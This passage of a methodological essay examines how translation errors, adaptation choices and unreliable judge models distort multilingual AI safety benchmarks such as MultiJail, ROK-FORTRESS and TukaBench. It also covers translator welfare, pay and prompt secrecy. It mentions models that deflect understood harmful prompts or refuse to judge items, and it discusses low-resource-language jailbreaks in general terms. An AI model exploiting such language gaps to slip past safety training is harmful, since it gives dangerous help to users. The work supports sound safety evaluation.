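Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, varied the language and the setting separately. The researchers, from the company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, assembled 1,235 harmful prompts about national security and public safety and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. Of these pairs, 565 mention nothing specific to a country and exist in English and Korean. The other 670 come in four versions. With biscuits instead of weapons, they would look like this:

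| | American setting | Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | The White House biscuit tin, in English | The Korean president's biscuit tin, in English |
| Korean | The White House biscuit tin, in Korean | The Korean president's biscuit tin, in Korean |

The translators were native Korean speakers who had shown they could translate and adapt text, and they received training for the project. They identified the American references, translated the prompt, replaced the references with comparable Korean ones and translated the result back into English. Reviewers then checked that the Korean was fluent, the intent hadn't changed and the replacements were equivalent. The team prohibited AI tools for this work. They list the review criteria but don't report an error rate.

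It is difficult to judge whether an adapted prompt is really equivalent to the original. Its back-translation should differ from the original, so a reviser has to decide whether each difference is acceptable, which requires knowing both countries as well as both languages. If the office in the Korean prompt keeps its biscuits in an unlocked kitchen and the office in the American prompt has a guarded pantry, the two requests aren't equally hard to fulfil, however good the Korean is.

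To score an answer, judge models go through up to seven yes-or-no questions about the harmful information it contains. More dangerous information counts for more, and the final score runs from 0 to 100. The researchers then estimate the effect of the setting by averaging the difference between American and Korean settings over both languages:

effect of setting = ½ × [(English, US − English, Korea) + (Korean, US − Korean, Korea)]

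Suppose a model scores 30 in English and 20 in Korean when the setting is American, and 28 in English and 22 in Korean when the setting is Korean. The average effect of the setting is ½ × [(30 − 28) + (20 − 22)] = 0. But the setting still matters, because switching to Korean lowers the score by ten points in the American setting and only six in the Korean one. An evaluator who translated only the American prompts would find the ten-point drop and might assume it also applied to requests about Korea.

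Lee and colleagues found something similar in real models. Korean versions drew less harmful answers overall, and in some models a Korean setting partly offset the effect of the language. When the researchers reduced the prompts to plain requests, the Korean versions still drew slightly less harmful answers from closed models, but they drew more harmful answers from open ones.

Lee and colleagues cite a project with a different result, CAGE, in which prompts adapted to Korea drew harmful answers more often than direct translations did. CAGE used prompts generated by models and covered broader kinds of harm, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But they make it hard to predict whether adapting a prompt will make a model look safer or more dangerous.

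Evaluators who want to compare languages should therefore keep the setting fixed and ask volunteers for a faithful translation. Those who want to know how a model treats requests that local people might make need transcreation or new prompts. They could ask volunteers for both, as ROK-FORTRESS did, but only if they store the versions separately. If each translator chooses the approach and the team doesn't record the choices, the prompts will be difficult to use for either purpose.

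### Writing the prompts in each language from the start

In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier sets rely too much on translation and on general lists of harms. They mention XSafety, MultiJail and PolyGuardPrompts, which is part of a project covering 17 languages. They built their own set, BabelSafe, by having language models extract rules from AI regulations in the original languages, then write safe and unsafe examples for each rule directly in the same language. The set has about 51,000 items in 13 language settings, with Canadian French counted separately.

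This avoids mistranslation, because there is no original to mistranslate. But a French prompt then has no exact English counterpart, so a difference between two languages' scores may just reflect different prompts. The method also requires models that write the language well and regulations to extract rules from. Its languages include Dutch, Japanese and Turkish, but none as poorly served as Jinghpaw or Tetun.

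Five models labelled the items, and the team kept only those that at least four models labelled the same way. It then recruited raters whose first or main language matched the text through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Ten people rated each of 80 items per language, about 2% of the whole set. On average, they agreed with the models' labels 81.6% of the time.

The 81.6% agreement isn't corrected for chance. If half of the items were safe and half unsafe, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, and 81.6% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.63. Like the figures for RTP-LX and RabakBench, it measures agreement on labels, not whether the prompts sound like something a native speaker would write.

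### What the papers record

The table compares how each set was made and what its main quality figure measures.

| Set | Languages | Who translated or wrote it | What people checked | Quality figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | English and 9 others | Native speakers | A random subset of the translations | Target of more than 97% passing |
| XSafety | 10 | Google Translate, with corrections by paid professionals | All translations twice, then a 10% sample | More than 99% of the sample passed |
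| RTP-LX | 28 | Professional translators | Toxicity and other harms | Agreement of 0.62 on harm |
| RabakBench | Singlish and 3 others | GPT-4o mini, with examples from professionals | 200 sampled translations | Average ratings from 2.49 to 4.09 out of 5 |
| Al Sahili and colleagues' set | English and 11 others | GPT-5-mini | 165 translations (planned) | No human figure yet |
| ROK-FORTRESS | English and Korean | Trained native speakers with translation skills | Fluency, intent and local references | No error rate in the account of the review |
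| BabelSafe | 13 language settings | Language models, without translation | Labels of 80 items per language | 81.6% agreement on labels |

None of these sets is a clear example of translation by unpaid, untrained volunteers. Professionals or specially trained people worked on four of them, and models wrote or translated two others. MultiJail is the only possible exception, because its account describes the translators only as native speakers and doesn't mention their experience or pay. Even if they were volunteers, they don't seem to have worked like a fan translation team, whose members discuss difficult lines and revise one another's drafts.

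The Aya project recruited thousands of volunteers, mostly to write and rate training examples. The nearest thing to a test of volunteers on translated evaluation data is the correction of FLORES in four African languages, but those volunteers had degrees in computing or linguistics.

The figures for XSafety and RabakBench are the most useful for judging the translations, because people produced them by looking at the translations themselves. But XSafety's figures combine nine target languages, so an average correction rate of 3.4% in the second round could mean 3.4% in every language, or 1% in eight languages and nearly 23% in the ninth. RabakBench gives separate ratings for each language, which show that the Tamil is much weaker than the Malay.

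Overall grades for a set can hide the same problem. Mustafa and Wu scored each set from 0 to 2 on up to nine features, including native data, local harm categories and community involvement. RabakBench and RTP-LX shared the highest total, 14 out of 18. None of the features measures translation accuracy, so a set can get the top score even though its own raters gave its Tamil version 2.49 out of 5. The grades are still useful for their intended purpose of comparing how sets represent languages and cultures.

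To judge a translated set, an evaluator still needs to know, for each language, how many prompts a second bilingual person compared with the original, how many of those had the wrong meaning, and whether anyone corrected the unchecked prompts. It would also help to know which prompts the translators deliberately adapted. A paper could report all of this in one extra table.

Volunteer teams may be able to produce such records more easily than a research group that receives finished files from a company. Steam's translation site already shows members the competing suggestions for a line, the comments on them and the moderator's decision. If a safety project used a similar site and asked revisers to mark each change as a correction or an adaptation, it could count the mistranslations in each language without extra work from the translators.

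## What translation errors do to safety scores, and which go unnoticed

A mistranslated prompt affects a safety score only if it changes how the model answers or how the judge model classifies the answer. A misspelled word may change neither, while a missing phrase can turn a request that models should refuse into one they should answer.

### Six errors and their effects

The table uses the harmful prompt "Explain how to empty the office biscuit tin without anyone noticing", except in the row on controls, which uses the harmless "Explain how to empty the office biscuit tin before washing it". The table applies to a judge that is given the translated prompt and counts any harmless answer as safe.

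| Error | What the translation asks | Likely effect | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened or omitted intent | How to empty the tin | Harmful-response rate too low | Someone who compares it with the English |
| Slang or euphemism taken literally | How to wash the tin, because the English said "clean out" | Harmful-response rate too low | Someone who compares it with the English and knows the slang |
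| Wrong dialect or register | The same thing, in the style of a legal notice | Could go either way | A native speaker, even without the English |
| Garbled prompt | How the office empties noticing | Harmful-response rate too low | Any speaker of the language |
| Harmless control that sounds harmful | How to loot the tin before washing it | Too many wrong refusals | Someone who compares it with the English |
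| More explicit wording | How to steal colleagues' biscuits | Harmful-response rate probably too low | Someone who compares it with the English |

Four of the six are hidden errors. Several of them also make the model look safer than it is, so an evaluator who hopes for a good result has little reason to look for them.

A softened prompt can push the rate up instead, depending on what the judge sees. Al Sahili and colleagues gave their judge the English original. If the translation asks only how to empty the tin, without mentioning theft, the model will probably explain it. The judge then compares that explanation with the original question about theft and may label it harmful, because it would help a thief.

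Well-meaning volunteers may make a prompt more explicit. If the English only hints at theft and their language has no equally vague expression, a clear sentence looks like a good translation. Models probably refuse the clear version more often.

A translation can get every word right and still change the register, which a reviser who checks only for wrong meanings would miss. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had native speakers recheck 30 MultiJail translations that they had rated as perfect but that had produced unusual results. In five, the speaker found the translated prompt less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than the English.

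### How far bad prompts move a score

Let q be the share of prompts that the translation damaged, a the harmful-response rate on the sound prompts, and b the rate on the damaged ones. Then:

measured rate = (1 − q)a + qb

If a perfect translation would have given the rate a across all prompts, the bias is q(b − a), so it depends on both how many prompts are damaged and how much the damage changes the rate.

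In an invented example, a test has 315 prompts, like MultiJail, and the translation damaged 15% of them, or about 47. The model answers 20% of the sound prompts harmfully but only 4% of the damaged ones:

0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 4% = 17% + 0.6% = 17.6%

The measured rate is 2.4 percentage points too low. That is less than the ordinary sampling margin of a test this size, which for a rate of 20% is about 4.4 points either way:

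1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 315) ≈ 4.4%

So an evaluator who saw 17.6% would have no reason to suspect the translation. But if the model scored 18% in English, it would look slightly safer in the other language when it was really slightly less safe.

Adding prompts of the same quality doesn't reduce the bias. With 3,150 prompts, the sampling margin would shrink to 1.4 points but the bias would still be 2.4 points, so the evaluator would be more confident in a wrong score.

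If the translation damaged 40% of the prompts, the measured rate would be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 4% = 13.6%. The bias of 6.4 points would then exceed the margin, and the model would look clearly safer in that language than in English. That share is quite possible in some languages. In the Jinghpaw version of FLORES+, more than half of the 50 checked sentences seem to have had major or critical errors.

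Translation errors distort comparisons less when the models are tested in the same language. Suppose a second, safer model gives harmful answers to 5% of the sound prompts and, like the first model, to 4% of the damaged ones. With q at 15%, it scores 4.85%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 15 points to 12.75, but their order stays the same.

Errors can also cancel out. If 10% of the prompts are so soft that only 4% of the answers are harmful, and another 5% are disguised so well that 50% are, the measured rate is:

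0.85 × 20% + 0.10 × 4% + 0.05 × 50% = 19.9%

This is almost exactly right, although 47 prompts are wrong. A plausible total is therefore poor evidence that a translation is good.

### The flawed prompts in MultiJail

Zhang and colleagues provide the best real data on this. They put MultiJail's prompts to 16 commercial models, most of them at several settings, and collected 1.9 million answers. One native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali then compared the translations with the English and rated them from 1 to 5. Of the 945 translations, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had noticeable problems, a total of 11%, although MultiJail's target was a pass rate above 97%. A single rater per language may be strict, but the worst cases are hard to dispute. For example, a question about drugging somebody's drink became, in Chinese, a question about how to drink it in secret.

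To find prompts that behaved oddly in one language, Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model from educational testing:

chance of a safe answer = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is how safe a model is in general, and δ adjusts this for the language. β is how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English, and γ is how much harder prompts are in that language overall. τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. A high τ means that a translated prompt drew more unsafe answers than expected from its English version.

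Poor and unintelligible translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. So if anything, the damaged prompts in MultiJail made models look less safe, the opposite of what happens in the invented example. But translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ.

One Bengali prompt shows how hard such results are to interpret. The English prompt is about how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm, but the Bengali translation has "heat" instead of "hot-wire". The judge still labelled 57% of the answers unsafe. Perhaps the models inferred the intended meaning from the mention of an alarm, or the odd wording got past their safety training. But the same prompt also had a very high τ in Thai, Korean and Italian, so the Bengali mistake can't be the whole explanation.

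The formula helps explain why a faulty translation can change the overall rate so little. If 11% of the prompts are flawed and the rate on them is ten points higher, the total rises by only 1.1 points. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) compared MultiJail's human translations with machine translations and found that the harmful-response rates differed by less than five points. The paper treats this as confirmation that machine translation is good enough for such attacks. That may be true for a rough test, but five points is a quarter of a 20% rate, and similar totals can hide errors that cancel out. The human translations also had faults. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) found that native speakers' prompts drew more harmful answers than machine-translated ones. But the speakers also adapted to the models'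 replies, so better translation can explain only part of the gap.

### Irrelevant answers that count as safe

Models often respond to a garbled prompt by answering about something else. If evaluators sort answers only into harmful and not harmful, an irrelevant answer counts as a success for the model's safety training.

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, used three categories: harmful, refused, and deflected, meaning that the answer neither helps nor refuses. Paid native speakers had corrected machine translations of the prompts, and GPT-4.1 sorted the answers. These are the averages for 16 models:

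| Answer | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

The models' refusal rate was 15 points lower in the African languages than in English. Deflected answers made up most of the difference, so the models look nearly as safe in the African languages when judged only by their harmful-response rate.

An evaluator can exclude deflected answers and calculate what share of the rest was harmful. According to *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), Shen and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2024. On TukaBench's averages, this share is 15.8 ÷ (15.8 + 78.1) = 16.8% in English and 17.2 ÷ (17.2 + 62.7) = 21.5% in the African languages, so excluding deflections widens the gap from 1.4 percentage points to 4.7. For GPT-3.5, an old model, it reverses the comparison. The model's harmful-response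 rate across all answers was slightly lower in the African languages than in English (38.1% against 39.9%), but once deflections are excluded, the rate was 68% in the African languages and 41% in English.

Both ways of counting are useful. A user who receives nonsense hasn't received dangerous help, so the ordinary rate describes the present risk fairly well. But this protection may disappear as the model gets better at the language. On one set of Amharic prompts, Grok-3 deflected about 50% and answered 13.1% harmfully, while the newer Grok-4.3 deflected about 27% and answered 18.4% harmfully.

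Models sometimes deflect prompts they understand. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful prompts in English, which it certainly understands, so some of these answers were probably a polite way of not helping. Still, models deflected less when the prompts mixed English into the African language, which suggests that comprehension was a large part of the problem. The deflection category doesn't distinguish between a model that reads Yoruba badly and a bad translation, so a Yoruba speaker has to read the prompt to tell which it was.

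Irrelevant answers distort the results for harmless prompts too. DeepSeek-3.2 answered 41% of TukaBench's harmless prompts in English but only 27% in Amharic. It deflected another 47% of the Amharic prompts with irrelevant answers. It refused the other 26%, compared with 48% in English, so the refusal rate alone makes its Amharic results look better.

In some evaluations, such as *Minionese* (2026), an attack succeeds whenever the judge doesn't classify the answer as a refusal, so nonsense can raise the harmful-response rate. If a model gives 10 harmful answers, 60 refusals and 30 irrelevant answers to 100 prompts, its rate is 10% by the usual rule, which counts only harmful answers, and 40% by this one. A badly garbled translation would therefore make the same model look safe under the usual rule and dangerous under this one.

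In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) give no safety credit to answers that are harmless only because they are incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. They call this "incidental non-assistance" and found it often in ten African languages. The small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.1 out of 100 for language quality in English and 8.4 in the African languages. Its safety score fell from 76.0 to 32.2. Many of its African-language answers would have counted as safe in a test that only labels answers safe or unsafe.

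The problem is much smaller for some models and languages. Zhang and colleagues found signs that the Grok models hadn't understood the prompt's language in 2.2% of their answers in low-resource languages. In Javanese, the worst case, removing these answers raised the harmful-response rate from 15.4% to 16.1%. An evaluator can't assume that the correction would be this small for Igbo or Amharic.

### Testing whether the intent survived

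Evaluators can check whether translated prompts keep their original intent, instead of inferring translation errors from the answers. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) do this with templates in *How I Aligned Your Model*. A language model replaces the harmful words in an English prompt with labelled gaps, which might produce "Explain how to [action] the office [container] without anyone noticing". It translates this harmless frame and then fills the gaps in the new language. Judge models check the translated frame, and later check that the finished prompt is still harmful, makes sense and keeps the original structure. Filling the same gaps with harmless words produces a matching control prompt.

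People fluent in the languages who also knew about AI safety then made 600 judgements on samples in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a control that should have lost the harmful intent still sounded harmful.

Models may be right to refuse such controls. Suppose 35% of the controls in a test sound harmful, and a model refuses 60% of these and 10% of the others. Its measured rate of wrong refusals is 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 60% = 27.5%, nearly three times its rate on the clearly harmless prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues accept that their figures may overstate the problem.

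They also point out that every translated prompt keeps the label of the English original. Filling one of the gaps with a local name can make the request more serious than its label suggests, and a reviewer who checks only whether the prompt is still harmful won't notice.

Wording can change the result even without a mistake. In one of the two collections, all seven models gave harmful answers more often to rephrased versions of the templates than to the main versions, by up to 3.7 points. If a volunteer's translation and a professional's produce rates of harmful answers three points apart, it's quite possible that neither contains an error.

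Volunteers have done at least one check of this kind. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied whether models agree with users' opinions, including ones that favour illegal activities. For each of 38 languages, they recruited two volunteers, mostly students they knew, to judge whether machine-translated prompts and answers kept the intended sensitivity and logic. The volunteers chose between "agree", "partially agree" and "disagree".

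The two volunteers for each language gave the same rating 90.2% of the time, which measures their agreement, not the share of good translations. That figure and the average kappa of 0.725 together imply that the most common rating made up a little under 80% of the total. If that rating was "agree", the volunteers had at least a partial objection to about one item in five. The paper doesn't describe any corrections. The workload is also surprising, because a volunteer who rated 150 items in each of the 33 topics would need about 41 hours for the 4,950 items, at 30 seconds each.

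To avoid garbled answers, Shah and colleagues gave each model two prepared answers, one agreeing with the user and one not, and measured which was assigned a higher probability. This prevents a model's poor grammar from affecting the result, but a mistranslation in the prepared answers could still affect it.

### Judge models make mistakes in the same languages

Even when prompts are translated perfectly, safety scores can be wrong, because the judge models that classify the answers tend to be less reliable in the languages that are hardest to translate into. Researchers don't always check how reliable the judges are in these languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of research on language technology, found 650 papers that mentioned judge models. Only 33 of them used judge models to evaluate multilingual or low-resource material, and only one of those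 33 combined the verdicts of several different judges.

Akinode and colleagues did check the judge, by having three native speakers per language independently sort 250 answers into the judge's three categories. The majority decided each answer's category, and the table shows how often three judge models agreed with that majority.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 80% | 75% | 72% |
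| Hausa | 70% | 76% | 74% |
| Chichewa | 66% | 71% | 68% |
| Yoruba | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| Igbo | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| Amharic | 57% | 63% | 60% |

The newer judges did better in most languages but still got roughly a third of the Igbo and Yoruba answers wrong, if the speakers were right. There was no matching human check in English, so some of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of the three categories.

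The judge, GPT-4.1, may also have missed many harmful answers. Native speakers labelled 32.7% of the sampled answers harmful. On the full set of prompts, GPT-4.1 judged an average of 18.4% of answers harmful for the same five models and languages. The sample may have contained harder prompts, but the native speakers' figure was higher for all five models.

A judge that misses harmful answers lowers the score just as a softened prompt does. If the true harmful-response rate is h, the judge recognises a share s of the harmful answers, and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then:

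measured rate = hs + (1 − h)f

Suppose the true rates of harmful answers are 18% in English and 20% in Igbo. In English, the judge recognises 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which gives a measured rate of 18.7%. In Igbo, it recognises 70% and wrongly flags 5%, which gives 18%. The model again looks safer in Igbo, this time without any translation error.

Translating answers into English before judging them, as *Minionese* does, changes the result but doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o score 163 Igbo answers both in the original and in English translation. GPT-4o judged 46.6% of them harmful in Igbo and 57.1% in English. Translation changed the verdict from safe to harmful for 31 answers and from harmful to safe for 14. For Swahili answers, the harmful share rose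 from 51.4% to 58.8%. GPT-4o may have missed harmful details in the original languages, or the translation may have made vague answers sound more definite. Only people who read Igbo could tell which happened in the Igbo answers.

Checking a judge through machine translation may overstate how well it agrees with people. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two evaluators labelled 30 answers per language and compared their labels with the judge's. Native speakers evaluated the answers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, while the evaluators relied on Google Translate for the other six languages. The average kappa was 0.75 for the three languages with native speakers and 0.91 for the other six, with perfect agreement in Swahili, Korean and Arabic. With only 30 answers per language, the difference could be chance, but it's also possible that machine translation removed subtleties on which a native speaker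 and the judge would disagree.

Azime and colleagues showed reviewers the judge's labels and asked whether they agreed. The reviewers accepted between 87% and 96% of the labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba, a far higher rate of agreement than in TukaBench. The judge Azime and colleagues used was newer and may well have been better. But reviewers who see the judge's label first may defer to it, so TukaBench's independent labels are stronger evidence.

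Some judge models refuse to judge certain items. When Azime and colleagues tested judges on AfriGuard, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no verdict for 5% of the items with unsafe prompts in English and 36% of those in African languages. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 63% and 71%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only one item in each group, so the team chose it. An evaluator who used one of the other judges and dropped the items without verdicts would be comparing different sets of prompts across languages, and the dropped prompts might well be the most dangerous.

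## Adapting the game methods to harmful prompts

The game teams' checks that rely on a few bilingual people would work for safety prompts too, but those that rely on a large audience mostly wouldn't. The table compares what makes each check work in a game with what a safety project could offer.

| Check or resource | What makes it work in a game | Is that present for safety prompts? |
|---|---|---|
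| Entrance test | Moderators can recognise a good translation | Yes, and harmless prompts with traps such as "clean out" would do |
| Style guide | Volunteers follow shared rules | Yes, but the main rule would be never to soften or sharpen a request |
| Glossary | The same terms keep coming up | Yes, particularly for slang |
| Votes | Many users know what sounds natural | Only for wording |
| Group discussion | Members can ask others about a difficult line | Partly, because secrecy limits whom they can ask |
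| Bilingual revision | A second person reads both languages | Yes, if the project can find one |
| Playing the game | The scene shows what a line should mean | Partly, because the model's answer gives some clues |
| Player reports | Thousands of people read the text | No |
| Love of the game | Fans know the story and want others to play it | No |

Bilingual revision has already caught the errors that matter most, those that change whether a response is safe. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) describes a competition whose organisers used GPT-4o mini to translate conversations into several languages. Human checkers, usually one per language, found such errors in the translations. The organisers then retranslated the set with the larger GPT-4o, and the checkers confirmed that it got the failed examples right, though it could have made new mistakes elsewhere. The checkers were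 graduate students and postdocs in linguistics, so ordinary volunteers might have caught fewer errors.

Fans who love a game have a reason to finish translating it and a good idea of what each line refers to. Loyalty to a language might also motivate volunteers, as it seems to have done for Facebook's Irish translators, but it doesn't help them understand an isolated English sentence.

### Running the prompt instead of playing the game

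The closest thing to playing a translated game is to send the translated prompt to a model and have a speaker of the language compare the answer with the English request. If the request is about how to empty a biscuit tin but the answer is about which biscuits to refill it with, the speaker has good reason to check the translation.

Checking a translation by reading the model's replies doesn't work when the model refuses. "I can't help with that" is a sensible reply to a correctly translated prompt and to many mistranslated ones, so the safest models' replies reveal the fewest errors. A project could also run the prompts on a less cautious model, but the speaker would then have to read more harmful answers.

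The MultiJail study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues gives an idea of how much such testing can find. Native speakers had rated 945 translations, 40 of them as poor or unintelligible. The researchers picked out the 50 translations with the most extreme results for their language, and six of these were among the 40. A random 50 would contain about two on average, so looking at unusual results was about three times as efficient as checking at random. But this method alone would have missed the other 34.

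Speakers can also notice that a correct translation no longer tests anything. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from several countries tested two models in ten languages. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the legal and cultural context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping the user copy it did not violate copyright there.

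The institutes' speakers added a "not applicable" label for answers that didn't fit the other categories. If no speaker of the language checks the labels, a few wrong ones can create an alarming result. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a 24% rate of unsafe answers for one group of Yoruba prompts, but that is only six answers. A model labelled them, and no Yoruba speaker checked the labels.

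### Distress, consent and pay

A volunteer who translates a safety set may have to read hundreds of requests for help with violence or abuse. No study seems to have examined how this affects translators, so the best evidence comes from content moderators, who remove harmful material from websites, and from red-teamers.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company and found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4%. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how much of this distress the job caused. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored about the same as those who saw it less often. A volunteer who translates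 for one evening a week may therefore be at less risk than a full-time moderator, who may also see images and videos.

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 moderators, data labellers and red-teamers and interviewed 22. People who spent more hours with harmful content tended to sleep worse, and some described intrusive thoughts and guilt. Only nine survey participants did red-teaming, so the survey provides limited evidence about that work. One red-teamer found it reassuring to use a prepared list of prompts because somebody else had written them.

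Translators also work from somebody else's text, but they have to find words in their own language that are just as threatening. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that playing a malicious role can be harmful in ways that viewing harmful material is not. It cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner and showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew the learner wasn't real. The signs were weaker but still present when the learner communicated only in text. This is an argument by analogy, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little direct research on red-teamers. The risk to translators is probably between that of reading harmful text and that of inventing it.

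Too much exposure may also make the translations worse. One person whom Zhang, Amores and colleagues interviewed said that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud their judgement. A reviser who has just read 200 threats may not notice that the next one is milder in translation than in the original. Short sessions would protect the reviser's wellbeing and the accuracy of the translated test.

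Some projects already warn people before they start. The speakers who rated MultiJail were volunteers, and Zhang, Patel and colleagues told them about the content and let them stop at any time. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) describes giving annotators a similar warning. A translation project should also let people refuse particular topics, since somebody who doesn't mind reading about fraud may be unwilling to read about child abuse.

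If a volunteer refuses to translate some prompts and nobody else translates them, the translated set would be milder than the English one, and the model would probably look safer in that language. The project would have to find another translator or leave those prompts out of the comparison in every language. In a language with only two volunteers, both may feel that they can't refuse, so the organisers should agree on a replacement before work starts.

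The case for paying translators is stronger for safety tests than for games. Fans get a game they want to play, whereas safety tests are unpleasant to work on and mainly benefit AI companies and their users. Pendse and colleagues note that OpenAI's own account of its work with outside red-teamers recommends fair compensation, informed consent and mental health resources. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 collections of multilingual tests and found that the makers of only 17 disclosed what they paid.

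Paying translators would not have to be very expensive. If translating and revising a prompt takes ten minutes in total, a set of 315 takes 52.5 hours. At the $19 to $54 an hour that one transcreation project paid, that is about $1,000 to $2,800 per language. Payment can attract people who don't know the language, so the entrance test would still be necessary. It can also tempt people to continue when they are upset. Paying by the hour, including for time spent on prompts they decide to skip, would reduce that pressure.

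### Keeping the prompts secret

Game teams can post a difficult line on a forum and ask for help. If a safety team posts a test prompt this way, the prompt may end up in a model's training data and make the test easier for that model. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that sensitive prompts can leak through translators, annotation websites and machine translation services.

A leaked translation can also spoil the original test. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, an exam-style test. All four then scored 2.8 to 11.3 percentage points higher on the English questions. Two methods for detecting leaks, designed for text in the original language, mostly failed to detect this training. The training was deliberate and included the correct answers, so an accidental leak of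 safety prompts might have a much smaller effect. Even so, the owner of an English test would have reason to worry about every translation team, including those working in languages the owner never plans to use.

More volunteers mean more chances of a leak. If each has a 2% chance of leaking the prompts, perhaps by pasting them into an online translator, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% for a team of five (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 64% for a crowd of 50. The smaller team is safer but has fewer people to question a mistranslation.

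One compromise is to publish one set of prompts and keep another secret. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, launched with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 confidential ones, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that the public prompts provide transparency, while the hidden ones help keep developers from tuning their systems to the test. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, goes further and publishes only examples that were never part of the live test.

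A volunteer project could let anyone translate and discuss the practice prompts, then invite the most accurate translators to work on the confidential ones. The open work would produce a glossary, give volunteers some experience and leave a record of who catches errors. The confidential translations would still need their own revision, because the open work couldn't reveal mistakes in them.

Even a perfectly discreet team can't keep the prompts secret forever, because evaluators have to send them to the models they test. *M-GATE* notes that some providers receive its items under their standard terms. The Frontier Model Forum recommends replacing test items regularly, so a volunteer team would have to stay together or train successors.

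### Legal and social risks to translators

In 2011 a Thai court sentenced Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, to two and a half years in prison for insulting the monarchy. He had translated parts of a banned biography of the king and posted them online while living in the United States. The broadcaster DW reported that police arrested him after he returned to Thailand for medical treatment. According to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, the court halved a five-year sentence because he pleaded guilty.

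Gordon published the translation in very different circumstances from a private safety test. Still, the case shows that a translator can go to prison for somebody else's words, and that living abroad may not be enough protection. A prompt about a monarch may be harmless to the researcher who wrote it but dangerous for the person who translates it into Thai. Organisers should get local legal advice before they assign such prompts, and remember that a translator may want to visit relatives in the country.

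Some threats come from armed groups instead of governments. Reuters' *Meta contractor dismissed threats to moderators by Ethiopia rebels* (2024) covers a lawsuit by former Facebook moderators in Kenya. Those who handled content from Ethiopia said members of a rebel group had targeted them over their work. According to evidence filed in the case, the contractor that employed them dismissed the threats. Volunteers would be even more exposed because they have no employer responsible for protecting them.

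Fan translators often want public credit, but safety translators should be able to use a pseudonym. A pseudonym may not hide them in a small language community, where people can recognise one another's writing or guess who was qualified. If hateful sentences leak without their context, neighbours may also think the translator meant them.

Volunteers may not be allowed to see some weapons and hacking prompts. The Frontier Model Forum notes that export-control laws can restrict who may handle such material in different countries. Vetted specialists who know the language should translate those prompts, even if volunteers translate well.

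### Estimating how many errors remain

A team can estimate how many errors it missed in at least three ways, depending on how many competent people it has.

With one reviser, the organisers can plant errors. They secretly change the meaning of 20 good translations and mix them with the rest. Suppose the reviser catches 16 of these, or 80%, and also finds 24 real errors. If real errors are equally easy to catch, there were about 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 of them, and six remain. (The organisers must remember to restore the 20 altered translations.)

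The estimate is rough, because a reviser who catches 16 out of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 56% to 94%, which would put the total between about 26 and 43. The estimate also depends on planting realistic errors. Changing "empty" to "elephant" would make the reviser's detection rate look far too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes software experiments that avoided this problem by putting real mistakes back into the documents where people had originally made or missed them. A translation team could likewise save errors from its early drafts to plant later, provided the reviser hadn't seen them.

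Two revisers allow an estimate from overlap. Suppose they check the same translations independently, one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first reviser caught 10 of the second's 15 errors, or two-thirds. If that reviser also caught two-thirds of all errors, the total is:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

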